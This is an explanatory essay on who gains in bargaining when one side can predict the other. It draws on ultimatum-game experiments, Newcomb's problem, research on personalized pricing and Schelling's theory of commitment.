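# Who gains in bargaining when one side can predict the other

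## What does it mean to bargain with someone who can predict you?

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal settle how to divide the gain. In the simplest models, neither side has special insight into the other. Here, one side, the predictor, can foresee something about how the other side, the predicted party, will behave. The predictor might be an experienced negotiator, a shop with a record of your past purchases, or an AI system. The question is which side ends up with more because of this ability to predict.

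Suppose you and a stranger can share 100 units of money if you agree on how to divide it. The stranger proposes a division, and you accept or reject it. If you reject it, neither of you gets anything. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here 100. Your reservation value is the worst deal that would leave you no worse off than no deal, here an offer of 0. If agreeing meant giving up another opportunity worth 20 to you, your reservation value would be 20 and the surplus would be 80. Your threshold is the lowest offer you will actually accept, which experimenters call the minimum acceptable offer. It may be higher than your reservation value, since many people would turn down 10 units even though 10 is more than nothing.

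A policy is a rule fixing what a party will do in each situation. For example, "refuse anything under 40" is a policy with a threshold of 40. The stranger's best response to a policy is the offer that leaves the stranger with the most. Against your policy, that offer is 40, since you would refuse 39 and would have accepted one unit less than 41. If the stranger offers 10 anyway, you can accept it or follow your policy and get 0. Commitment means making yourself unable or unwilling to depart from a policy later, even when departing would leave you better off.

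Most of what follows depends on distinguishing your reservation value from your threshold, which are easy to confuse. Your reservation value depends on your alternatives and your tastes, so you cannot raise it just by deciding to. You can at least try to choose your threshold, because it concerns how you act.

### The ultimatum game

Economists call the bargain above, with one offer and one answer, the ultimatum game. The proposer makes the offer, and the responder accepts or refuses it. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that the experiment began with a grant of 1,000 German marks and that researchers have since run thousands of versions.

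Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. The responder moves last, choosing between the offer and nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount. The proposer can predict this, and so offers the smallest positive amount, 1 unit, and keeps 99. An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, which is why some authors give the solution as 100 to 0 and others as 99 to 1.

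Other outcomes are also stable. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies each of which is a best response to the other. "Refuse anything under 40" and "offer 40" form such a pair, and so do the same policies with 70 in place of 40. Güth and Kocher point out that every possible division of the money is an equilibrium. Backward induction rules out all but the most lopsided divisions, because the others rest on a threat that the responder would not want to carry out. A set of UC San Diego lecture slides explains that planning to refuse positive offers is a good idea only if it changes what the proposer does, and that refusing an offer never makes sense once the proposer has made it.

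In experiments, people usually offer much more than the textbook solution, and they often refuse low offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders refused 16% of offers. Güth and Kocher put typical offers at 40 to 50%, with acceptance falling towards zero once offers drop below 20%. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, combined several such meta-analyses and found that the most common offer is an even split and that fewer than 4% of offers are close to the textbook solution (a tenth of the money or less). They also found that responders' thresholds for accepting an offer average 27%, while offers average 41.5%.

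Results vary a good deal around the averages. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a unit of an economics textbook, compares farmers in Kenya with university students in the United States. The table below uses its acceptance rates to calculate the proposer's expected take, which is the proposer's share multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

| Offer (% of the money) | Farmers who accept | Proposer's expected take | Students who accept | Proposer's expected take |
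|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 60% | 54 |
| 20 | 10% | 8 | 65% | 52 |
| 30 | 52% | 36 | 85% | 59.5 |
| 40 | 96% | 58 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The students do not fit the rule of thumb about 20%, since most of them accepted even a tenth of the money. The best offer is 40 to a farmer and 30 to a student, and these were also the most common offers within each group. So the proposers may have been less generous than they look. They behaved much like selfish people who knew how often local responders refused different offers but could not tell individual responders apart.

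### What a predictor might know

A predictor could foresee what a deal is worth to you, the policy you will follow, or the single action you will take. "Being predictable" can mean any of these, and each has different consequences.

A bargainer may know what a deal is worth to the other side. A plumber who learns that every rival would charge you 300 for the same repair knows roughly the most that it makes sense for you to pay. Economists assume this kind of knowledge in the limiting case of perfect price discrimination, where a seller charges each buyer exactly that buyer's valuation. But knowing someone's alternatives isn't enough to predict which offers they will accept. In the ultimatum game, the proposer knows from the instructions exactly how much money the responder loses by refusing, yet responders still reject about one offer in six.

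A responder who refuses 10 units may resent the unequal split so much that accepting would leave them worse off than getting nothing. Their true reservation value is then above 10, and the refusal involves no bluff or commitment. Güth and Kocher lean towards this explanation, in which responders compare their share with the proposer's and become frustrated when theirs is much lower. An experimenter cannot tell from a refusal alone whether it reflects resentment or a bluff or commitment, because the experimenter sees the responder's threshold but not the feelings behind it.

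A proposer gains more from knowing your policy, and the table allows a rough estimate of how much more. The estimate assumes that anyone who accepts a given share would also accept a larger one, and that offers move in steps of 10. A proposer who knew each student's threshold would offer 10 to the 60% who accept 10, 20 to the next 5%, and so on. The proposer would keep 80 on average, compared with 59.5 from the best single offer to everybody. With the farmers, the same knowledge would raise the average only from about 58 to 66, because their thresholds are higher to begin with. The estimate also assumes that thresholds stay fixed, which is a large assumption if the responders know that the proposer can predict them.

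*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) reviews models in which the lowest offer a responder will accept can evolve. In most of them, being ready to refuse is a handicap because refusing always costs money. The exception is a model in which proposers have some way to learn what a responder will accept. Responders known to accept less than others then get lower offers, so their willingness to accept can be a disadvantage. Refusing still costs money in this model, but responders who are ready to refuse gain because proposers avoid making them low offers.

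Predicting a single action is narrower than predicting your policy, the rule behind that action, which also covers offers that nobody ever makes. Suppose the stranger offers you 15 units and can tell from your face that you are about to accept. The stranger may be exactly right about that and still have no idea whether you would have accepted 10.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which a prediction of your choice fixes what you can gain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record examines you and then prepares two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that you will take both. You then choose whether to take the opaque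 box or both. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so almost always get $1 million, while people who take both almost always get $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected winnings if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The argument for taking both is that your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever it holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with taking both in any version that could be staged today, but begins by conceding that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

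Wolpert and Benford (2010) recall in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb himself would have taken one box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" When *Scientific American* ran the puzzle, 89 of the first 148 correspondents favoured one box and 37 favoured both, according to Nozick's count in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Professional philosophers leaned the other way in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, where 39% of the 1,071 respondents preferred two boxes and 31% preferred one.

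In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had people play for real money. One box held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing, depending on what an AI system had supposedly predicted they would choose. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what was in the second box. No AI actually made predictions, so the result concerns people's beliefs about AI rather than its abilities. The choice to give up the dollar is also hard to explain as an attempt to maximize expected winnings. It pays more on average only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time, and participants in the follow-up study estimated the system's accuracy at about 62% on average. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar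 estimates.

The two arguments have counterparts in the ultimatum game. The case for taking both boxes resembles backward induction, in which the responder accepts the offer because refusing cannot improve it. The case for taking one box resembles the argument that people who refuse low offers do not get many of them. The parallel is imperfect because a responder sees the offer before answering, whereas Newcomb's player chooses without seeing inside the opaque box. Newcomb's predictor also has no stake in the outcome, while in a bargain every unit you gain comes out of the predictor's share.

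Some of the magazine's correspondents said their answer would depend on whether the predictor had already made the prediction when they started to think. If not, they would resolve to take one box, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. Against a good enough predictor, the resolution helps only if you will keep it, and the same is true of a commitment in bargaining.

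### Two results about one game

Two findings about prediction in bargaining seem to contradict each other. The extraction result is that a predictor leaves the predicted party with no more than its reservation value. For example, if the stranger can tell that you will accept 1 unit, you get 1 unit. The commitment result is that a party with a binding policy can take most of the surplus if the other side foresees that policy. If the stranger can tell that you will refuse anything under 90 and cannot back down, the stranger does best to offer 90. The commitment result goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice.

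*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which two players divide 12 euros. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing, so the surplus from agreement is 10 euros. The responder always begins by entering a minimum acceptable offer. In one treatment, the proposer makes an offer without seeing this minimum. In the other, the proposer sees it before making an offer, and the responder cannot go below it afterwards. If both players care only about their own money, theory predicts that the proposer gets 12 euros and the responder 0 when the minimum is hidden, and that the proposer gets 2 and the responder 10 when it is visible. The proposer correctly foresees what the responder will accept in both cases. The difference is that when the minimum is visible, the responder chooses it knowing that the proposer will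 see it before making an offer, and the whole surplus goes to the responder.

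## When does the predictor take all the gains?

It is easiest to see how the predictor takes all the gains when the predicted party's threshold cannot change and the predictor makes the only offer, as in the ultimatum game or a shop with a single seller. In the first example below, prediction only moves money from one side to the other. In the second, it also creates new gains, and the predictor keeps those too.

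### Reading thresholds in the ultimatum game

Suppose a proposer has 100 units to divide with a responder whose lowest acceptable offer is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, each equally likely. A proposer who knows only these odds has to make every responder the same offer. An offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with 50. An offer of 40 would leave 60, but it fails one time in five, so it yields 48 on average. Offers of 30, 20 and 10 yield averages of 42, 32 and 18. So the proposer offers 50, and every responder gets 50, including those who would have accepted 10.

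A proposer who can predict each responder's threshold exactly offers that amount. The proposer then keeps 90, 80, 70, 60 or 50, which averages 70, and the responders' average falls from 50 to 30. Responders accept every offer with or without the prediction, so prediction only moves an average of 20 units from responder to proposer.

Responders with lower thresholds bear more of this loss. Someone with a threshold of 50 loses nothing, while someone with a threshold of 10 loses 40. Responders with low thresholds had been getting more than they would have accepted only because the proposer couldn't tell them apart from those with high thresholds. Economists call this extra amount an information rent.

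The proposer has pushed each responder down to a threshold, which may be higher than the responder's reservation value. If a responder would be better off with 1 unit than with none but habitually rejects anything below 30, the proposer still has to offer 30. Full extraction therefore requires thresholds no higher than reservation values, which models of shopping usually assume.

### A seller who knows what each buyer would pay

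A shop with fixed prices plays a similar game with its customers, who either pay the price or leave. A buyer's reservation value, also called their valuation or willingness to pay, is the most they would pay. Suppose there is only one seller, the product costs nothing to make, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

At a price of *p*, the share of potential buyers who buy is (100 − *p*)/100, so the profit per potential buyer is *p*(100 − *p*)/100. This is highest at a price of 50, where half of the potential buyers buy and the profit is 25. Those who buy value the product at 75 on average and pay 50, so they gain an average of 25 each, or 12.5 averaged over all potential buyers. The other half value it at 25 on average and don't buy, although supplying them would cost nothing, so a further 12.5 per potential buyer is lost.

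A seller who knows every valuation charges each person exactly what the product is worth to them. This is perfect, or first-degree, price discrimination. Everyone buys, and the seller's profit doubles to 50. Half of the extra 25 comes from people who were already buying, and half comes from new customers. The buyers gain nothing from the trade, including the new customers.

### Why partial information can help or hurt buyers

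Most sellers who vary their prices know only which group a buyer belongs to, such as students or pensioners. Economists call this third-degree price discrimination. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that some way of sorting buyers into groups can produce every combination of profit and buyers' total gain within three limits. Buyers' total gain cannot fall below zero, because they can refuse to buy. Profit cannot fall below what the best single price would earn, because the seller can ignore the information. Together, buyers and the seller cannot gain more than the value of all the worthwhile trades.

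The seller above can therefore make a profit of anything from 25 to 50, and the buyers can gain anything from 0 to 25, as long as the two add up to no more than 50. If the seller has no information about individual buyers, the buyers gain 12.5. If the seller has some, they could gain as much as 25 or nothing at all, and the seller's profit could be 25 in either case.

In the working paper behind the article, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) use an example with five equally common valuations. In a group of 75 buyers, 15 would value the good at each of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. The table compares outcomes under four kinds of information. Buyers' surplus is the total buyers would have been willing to pay minus the total they do pay.

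| What the seller can tell | Prices | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Value of lost trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $3 | $135 | $45 | $45 |
| Groups that help buyers | $1, $2 or $3 | $135 | $90 | $0 |
| Groups that hurt buyers | $4 or $5 | $135 | $0 | $90 |
| Every valuation | $1 to $5 | $225 | $0 | $0 |

The helpful sorting mixes a few people with high valuations into groups where most people have low ones. One group has all 15 of the $1 buyers and three buyers from each higher level. The seller earns $27 from this group either by charging $1 and selling to all 27 people or by charging $3 and selling to nine, so the seller loses nothing by charging $1. A second group has the remaining 12 of the $2 buyers and eight from each level above, and the seller earns as much from it at $2 as at $3. The last 12 people pay $3. Everyone buys, and nobody pays more than the original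 price.

A harmful sorting puts all of the $5 buyers in one group with ten of the $3 buyers, and all of the $4 buyers in another group with the other five $3 buyers. It splits the $1 and $2 buyers about evenly between the groups. The seller now earns as much by charging $5 in the first group and $4 in the second as by charging $3 in both. At the higher prices, only 30 people buy, and each pays their full valuation. The seller is indifferent between two prices in most of these groups, but moving a few people between groups would be enough to make the seller prefer one.

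The main theorem still stands, but Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a secondary claim, that a seller can always get the same outcome by charging one definite price in each group. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, studied sellers with several products. They found that a sorting that gives buyers the whole improvement is guaranteed to exist only if such a seller would maximize its profit by offering just its best product in every market.

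The theorem describes which outcomes are possible, and a seller who chooses which data to collect will choose data that raise profit. Even so, not every improvement in the data hurts buyers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) gives an example with six buyers who value a product at $1, $2 and so on up to $6. The best single price is $4, which leaves the buyers with a surplus of $3. If the seller can identify only the $1 buyer, the surplus is still $3. If the seller can also tell the $2 and $3 buyers from the rest, the surplus rises to $4, because those two now pay $2. If the seller knows every valuation, the surplus falls to zero.

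### The ZipRecruiter experiment

Dubé and Misra also tested personalized pricing on real customers of ZipRecruiter, an online service that helps employers find job applicants. In 2015, ZipRecruiter charged small employers $99 a month. In the first experiment, each of 7,867 prospective customers was shown a price picked at random from ten between $19 and $399. About 36% signed up at $19, 24% at $99 and 11% at $399. The customers had already answered questions about their business and the job they wanted to fill, including where the job was and whether it came with medical benefits. The researchers used 12 of these answers to estimate how each employer would respond to different prices.

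The estimates showed that ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little to maximize its profit. The best single price was $327, which would raise expected revenue per prospective customer from about $25 to $39, or 55%. Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the extra revenue is nearly all profit. Personalized prices would raise revenue by a further 19%, to about $47. Most of the improvement, about $14, would therefore come from learning about customers in general, and about $8 would come from telling them apart.

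The researchers then ran a second experiment on new customers. They charged some $99, some $249 and some a personalized price, which ZipRecruiter capped at $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices. These figures were close to the researchers' predictions. The advantage of personalized prices over $249 fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

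Dubé and Misra estimate that personalized pricing without a cap would reduce customers' total surplus by 25% compared with a single price of $327, and that this loss would exceed the seller's gain. Yet 63% of customers would be better off because they would pay less than $327. The losses would fall on a minority, mostly larger employers with full-time staff and generous benefits, some of whom would face prices in the thousands of dollars. With the $499 cap, customers' total surplus would fall by only 2%, while revenue would still be 8% higher than with the single price.

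The finding that most customers gain depends on comparing personalized prices with $327, a price ZipRecruiter never charged. Every personalized price calculated from the first experiment was higher than the $99 customers paid before the study. Dubé and Misra chose $327 because they expected a maturing company to eventually find its most profitable single price. That choice is reasonable for isolating the effect of prediction, but a customer whose bill rises from $99 to $200 would probably not feel better off.

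The researchers also calculated what would happen if ZipRecruiter could use only some of the answers. They tried 62 combinations, and in every one the customers' total surplus was lower than with the single price. In some, it was also lower than when ZipRecruiter used all the answers. This is consistent with the theory, since sorting customers less precisely can put some of them in groups where the most profitable price is higher.

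### How close real predictions come to perfect

ZipRecruiter's personalized prices fell far short of perfect price discrimination. Dubé and Misra estimate that these prices would earn 30% of what a seller who knew every customer's valuation could earn, and that the best single price would earn about 25%. Knowing 12 facts about each customer therefore closed only a small part of the gap. Employers who gave identical answers still differed in how much they would pay. Dubé and Misra doubt that more data would solve the problem, because even shoppers whose purchases a firm has tracked for years switch brands unpredictably.

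More recent studies use records of real purchases to simulate the effects of personalized prices. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Riders choose between offers with different prices and waiting times, so the researchers could estimate how much each regular rider cared about money and about waiting. Personalized prices based on these estimates would raise the platform's profit by about 8% compared with prices that ignored individual tastes. Riders' total surplus would fall by about 2%, although 62.5% of riders would be better off. The riders who cared least about price and waiting would lose about half of their surplus.

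*Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study with similar results, in which Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano modelled personalized prices for 20,748 loyalty-card holders at a US supermarket. Most shoppers would gain, but larger losses for a minority could outweigh those gains. The same pattern appears at ZipRecruiter and Liftago, probably because the people who would pay the most have the most surplus to lose.

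None of this shows how often companies set people's prices using such predictions. Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, was criticized after the advocacy group Groundwork found that its prices varied between customers. But according to the essay *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, Groundwork found no evidence that Instacart based those prices on customers' individual characteristics. A company that tests prices at random can show two people different prices without predicting anything about either of them.

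AI shopping assistants might give sellers much better information about what buyers would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for headphones on behalf of invented consumers, such as a consultant who takes a lot of long flights. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a maximum price between $50 and $500 without stating it. A second model read the shopping model's conversation with a seller and estimated that maximum. Its estimates rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the intended maximum, and they were off by $48 on average. Removing mentions of the consumer's job and lifestyle from the conversation made little difference, because the shopping model's questions and reactions to prices revealed enough. When the shopping model had a secret budget and no description, the estimates were off by $92 on average and barely tracked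 the budget. Real consumers are harder to read than invented ones, though, because a real consultant who flies a lot may be unusually stingy about headphones.

Errors can hurt a predictor badly, because an offer that is slightly too low loses the whole deal. In the earlier example, where responders have thresholds from 10 to 50, suppose the proposer sometimes misreads the threshold, with each of the four wrong values equally likely. A proposer who is right 90% of the time can keep 66 units on average, close to the 70 that a perfect reader keeps. One who is right 60% of the time can keep only 54.4, partly because it has to allow for mistakes. After reading a threshold of 10, for example, it does better to offer 20 than 10. A proposer who is right a third of the time or less should ignore the reading and offer everybody 50, even though a blind guess would be right only a fifth of the time.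 Most of the benefit of prediction in this example comes only at high accuracy, so results from today's pricing systems may be a poor guide to what a much better predictor could take.

### What the extraction result assumes

Even a seller who predicts perfectly can't take all the gains if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose two sellers with no costs both know that you value a product at 80. If one charges 80, the other can charge 79 and get the sale, so they have reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero. Your reservation value now depends on the rival's price as well as on how much you want the product.

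Drivers on Liftago bid against each other for each ride, and the platform takes 10% of the winning bid. Buchholz and colleagues simulated the platform setting prices itself, without using any information about individual riders. Riders' surplus fell by a third, and by about another 2% when the platform also personalized its prices. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published in Microeconomic Insights, concludes that market power explains most of the harm to riders and drivers.

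The predictor must also make the final offer. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the seller names a price and the buyer can only accept or refuse it. If the buyer names the price instead, and the seller has no costs and no other buyer, the buyer can offer 1. A seller who cares only about money will accept, even after correctly predicting that the buyer would have paid 80. Knowing this doesn't help the seller, because the price depends only on the lowest offer the seller will accept.

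Finally, thresholds have to stay the same when people know that someone is predicting them. Dubé and Misra reasonably assume that ZipRecruiter's customers described their businesses truthfully, because ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices, false answers would have brought in less suitable job applicants, and customers could not easily have worked out which answers led to a lower price. They accept that their findings may not apply where buyers can change their behaviour to get a better price. Responders in the ultimatum game face a much simpler calculation. If the proposer can read thresholds, someone with a threshold of 10 gets 10 and someone with a threshold of 50 gets 50, so anyone who can choose a threshold before the proposer reads it has a reason to choose a high one.

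## When does the predictable side win?

A high threshold helps against a good predictor only if you would stick to it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how bargainers can make sure they stick to a threshold.

Schelling considered the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and much less to its owner. Both know that any price in between is better for each of them than no sale. So if one side insists on a price, the other knows that the first would concede rather than lose the sale. Each side's best demand depends on what it expects the other to concede, so this reasoning doesn't determine a price. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In this example, one side can settle the price by giving up its ability to concede.

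### Binding yourself and making it known

Suppose the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay only $16,000. Saying so won't persuade an owner who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. Schelling's buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. The buyer still gains $4,000 by paying $16,000, but paying even $1 more would leave them $1,001 worse off than not buying, so the owner has to choose between taking $16,000 and keeping the house.

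The bet lowers the buyer's reservation value from $20,000 to $16,000. A seller who reads reservation values perfectly would charge $16,000, as the extraction result predicts, but the buyer gains $4,000 because the penalty starts so abruptly. Schelling contrasts this with a buyer who likes the house because it is near their business, then moves the business away. That buyer also pays $16,000 but gains nothing, because the house really is worth only $16,000 to them after the move.

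The third party to the bet collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the owner can offer this person a modest sum to cancel it. Betting with many people would make that harder. Schelling also describes commitments that involve no bet. A buyer can send an agent who has no authority to go above $16,000 and cannot get new instructions in time. Union leaders who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, can stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted less than $2. A government can negotiate under a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change.

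These commitments work only if the other side knows about them. If the owner of the house hasn't heard about the buyer's bet and holds out for $18,000, there is no sale, even though the buyer would have gained from one at that price. Much of Schelling's essay is therefore about how to display commitments convincingly. For example, a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

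An accurate predictor needs no such display, because it can foresee that the buyer will walk away at $16,001 whether or not anyone mentions the bet. It can also see through a bluff. Schelling describes a buyer who would really pay 20 but feels resolved not to go above 16. Schelling wonders whether even the buyer knows what would happen if the seller held firm. A perfect predictor would not have to guess, as an ordinary seller does. Prediction therefore helps bargainers who have bound themselves and hurts those who are only pretending.

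Schelling summed up the tactic by saying that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". A driver who has sped up too much to stop has fewer options than one who can still brake, but if the other driver realizes this, the other driver has to yield. Committing yourself leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision.

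To set practical problems aside, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. The buyer can say "$16,000, cross my heart" and get that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If only some people belong to this culture, and everybody knows who they are, members have an advantage because only they can make a final offer. If two members bargain by letter, both may commit to incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A predictor may be able to bind itself too, which creates the same danger, but we assume for now that only the predicted party can.

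### Why ignorance is a different advantage

A bargainer can also benefit from not knowing something, which is easily confused with the benefit of commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. A threat works by changing what someone expects, so it cannot influence a person who never receives it or doesn't understand it. For example, a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom without reaching the victim's friends or relatives. In the 1956 essay, Schelling suggested that a law confining them all as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make the crime unprofitable, though he admitted that this was perhaps impractical.

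Unlike the relatives, who are safe because of what they don't know, a committed bargainer may know everything and benefits because the other side knows about the commitment. In one of Schelling's examples, a police officer writes a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver. The officer can hear and understand any threat the driver makes but can no longer cancel the ticket.

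Ignorance also helps only if the other side knows about it before committing to a threat. Schelling notes that being out of town is no help once the other side has committed to a threat and sent a messenger to deliver it, and both sides then lose. Someone known to be unreachable is safer, because the other side gains nothing by committing to a threat that person will never hear.

Even then, ignorance protects only against threats. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game cannot understand the proposer's warning that 10 units is the final offer. The warning has no effect, but if the responder would accept 10 anyway, a proposer who can predict this will still offer 10. The responder gets 90 only if it has a policy of refusing anything less and the proposer foresees this. A party that understands less than its opponent might have such a policy by habit or design, but it doesn't get one just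 by understanding less.

### Choosing the threshold first

Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 100 units. The responder first commits to a minimum offer it will accept, which can be any whole number. The proposer sees this minimum and makes one offer. The responder accepts if the offer meets the minimum, and otherwise both get nothing.

Backward induction starts with the last real choice, which is the proposer's because the responder's answer is now automatic. The proposer does best by offering exactly the threshold, as long as it is below 100. The responder can work this out in advance and choose the threshold that brings the highest offer.

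| Responder's threshold | Proposer's best offer | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | Any offer | 0 | 100 or 0 |

With a threshold of 99, the proposer can have 1 unit or nothing, and takes the 1. A threshold of 100 is riskier because the proposer gets nothing either way, so has no reason to offer 100. A responder who cares only about money and doesn't want to rely on the proposer's goodwill chooses 99.

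This is the textbook solution of the ultimatum game with the roles reversed. In the textbook version, the proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for 99 and the responder accepts what is left, whereas here the responder's threshold is the demand. The two cases differ only in who fixes a position first, and Schelling accordingly described a first commitment as a kind of first move.

The reversal disappears if the threshold is not binding, because the textbook solution then applies. It also disappears if the threshold is binding but the proposer can neither see nor predict it. The threshold then has no influence on the offer, so raising it can only cause the responder to lose deals. For example, if the responder fixes a threshold of 99 but the proposer expects a low one and offers 1, both get nothing.

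The proposer may therefore be better off unable to read thresholds. In the earlier example with fixed thresholds from 10 to 50, reading them raised the proposer's average from 50 units to 70. If those responders could choose binding thresholds before the proposer read them, they would all choose 99, and the proposer would keep 1 unit.

The responder also needs to know something about the proposer. If the proposer could get 5 units by walking away, a threshold of 99 would end the negotiation, and the best safe threshold would be 94. Schelling lists this among the dangers of commitment, since a bargainer can take an immovable position beyond what the other side can concede. He also allows that a seller might be so enraged by the buyer's bet that they keep the house out of spite. A proposer left with 1 unit out of 100 might react the same way, and later sections describe experiments that test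 this.

### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants a crash. The table uses the rankings in Brams and Kilgour (2017), *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst. Your ranking comes first in each cell.

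| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| You drive straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other driver can foresee your move perfectly, and you know this. If you are going to swerve, the predictor's best reply is to drive straight, which gives you 2. If you are going to drive straight, the predictor's best reply is to swerve, which gives you 4. So you do better by driving straight. Foreseeing this doesn't help the predictor, who has to swerve and settle for 2 to avoid a crash.

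The comparison with ordinary Chicken depends on how much the drivers care about each outcome. If the rankings were amounts of money and neither driver could predict the other's move, there would be one equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and gets 2.5 on average. When one driver can predict the other, the predictor gets less than that (2) and you get much more (4).

Steven Brams, a political scientist, named this the paradox of omniscience and looked for it in all the simplest games, in which two players each have two possible moves and rank the four outcomes without ties. There are 78 such games, counting games that differ only in how the players or moves are labeled as the same game. In 57 of them, the players disagree about which outcome is best. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of a 1983 book about games between ordinary people and a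 "superior being", Brams found the paradox in six games, including Chicken.

Each of the six games has two equilibria, one that is the first player's favourite outcome and one that is the second player's. Neither player has a move that is best whatever the other does. Some of the games have milder stakes than Chicken. Suppose you and a friend prefer different restaurants, but each of you would rather eat at the other's favourite than eat alone. If you can't call each other and your friend can foresee where you will go, you do best by going to your own favourite, because your friend will follow and get their second choice.

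Brams found two further games in which the predicted player gets its second choice, while the predictor gets an outcome lower in its own ranking. Both would prefer another outcome, but they cannot reach it. If the predicted player made the necessary move, the predictor would have an even better reply that left the predicted player worse off, so the predicted player avoids that move.

Brams stresses that the paradox requires the predicted player to know about the prediction. Suppose you don't know that the other driver in Chicken can foresee your move. You might play it safe and swerve, since that guarantees you at least 2, while driving straight could leave you with 1. The predictor foresees this and drives straight, so the predictor gets 4 and you get 2, the reverse of what happens when you know about the prediction. The paradox also requires you to know that the predictor will act on the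 prediction, because if you drive straight and the predictor foresees it but doesn't swerve, you will crash.

Those six games are a small share of the 78, and prediction can have very different effects in others. Brams and Kilgour found eight games in which an accurate enough prediction leads both players to an outcome that each ranks first or second, and that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Three of these resemble Newcomb's problem. One of your moves, like taking both boxes, is better for you whatever the predictor does. But if you make that move, a perfect predictor's reply leaves you with your third-best outcome. If you make the other move, you get your second-best outcome and the predictor gets its best. Both sides gain from the prediction in these games, and the predictor never ends up with a lower-ranked outcome than the predicted player.

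The number of games is also weak evidence of how often the paradox arises in life, since there is no reason to think people meet the 78 games equally often. Brams used the games to think about theology, and in *Superior Beings* he describes the results as conceptual guides without empirical support. He also proposed a way out of the paradox, in which players can keep making moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jordan (2023) replies in *Game theory and omniscience* that there is no way out in normal games. For bargaining, the dispute is about whether refusing an offer is final. If the proposer can make a better offer or the responder can reconsider, the game is different from the one in which a threshold of 99 succeeds.

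### When the other side sees a mixed strategy

Schelling reasoned mostly from examples. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits him with pushing game theorists to build general models of commitment and timing. In the standard model, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses a best reply. This is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 showed how a firm can benefit by committing to a production level before its rival does. A predictor that foresees your strategy and replies to it is a follower, even if it acts before you do.

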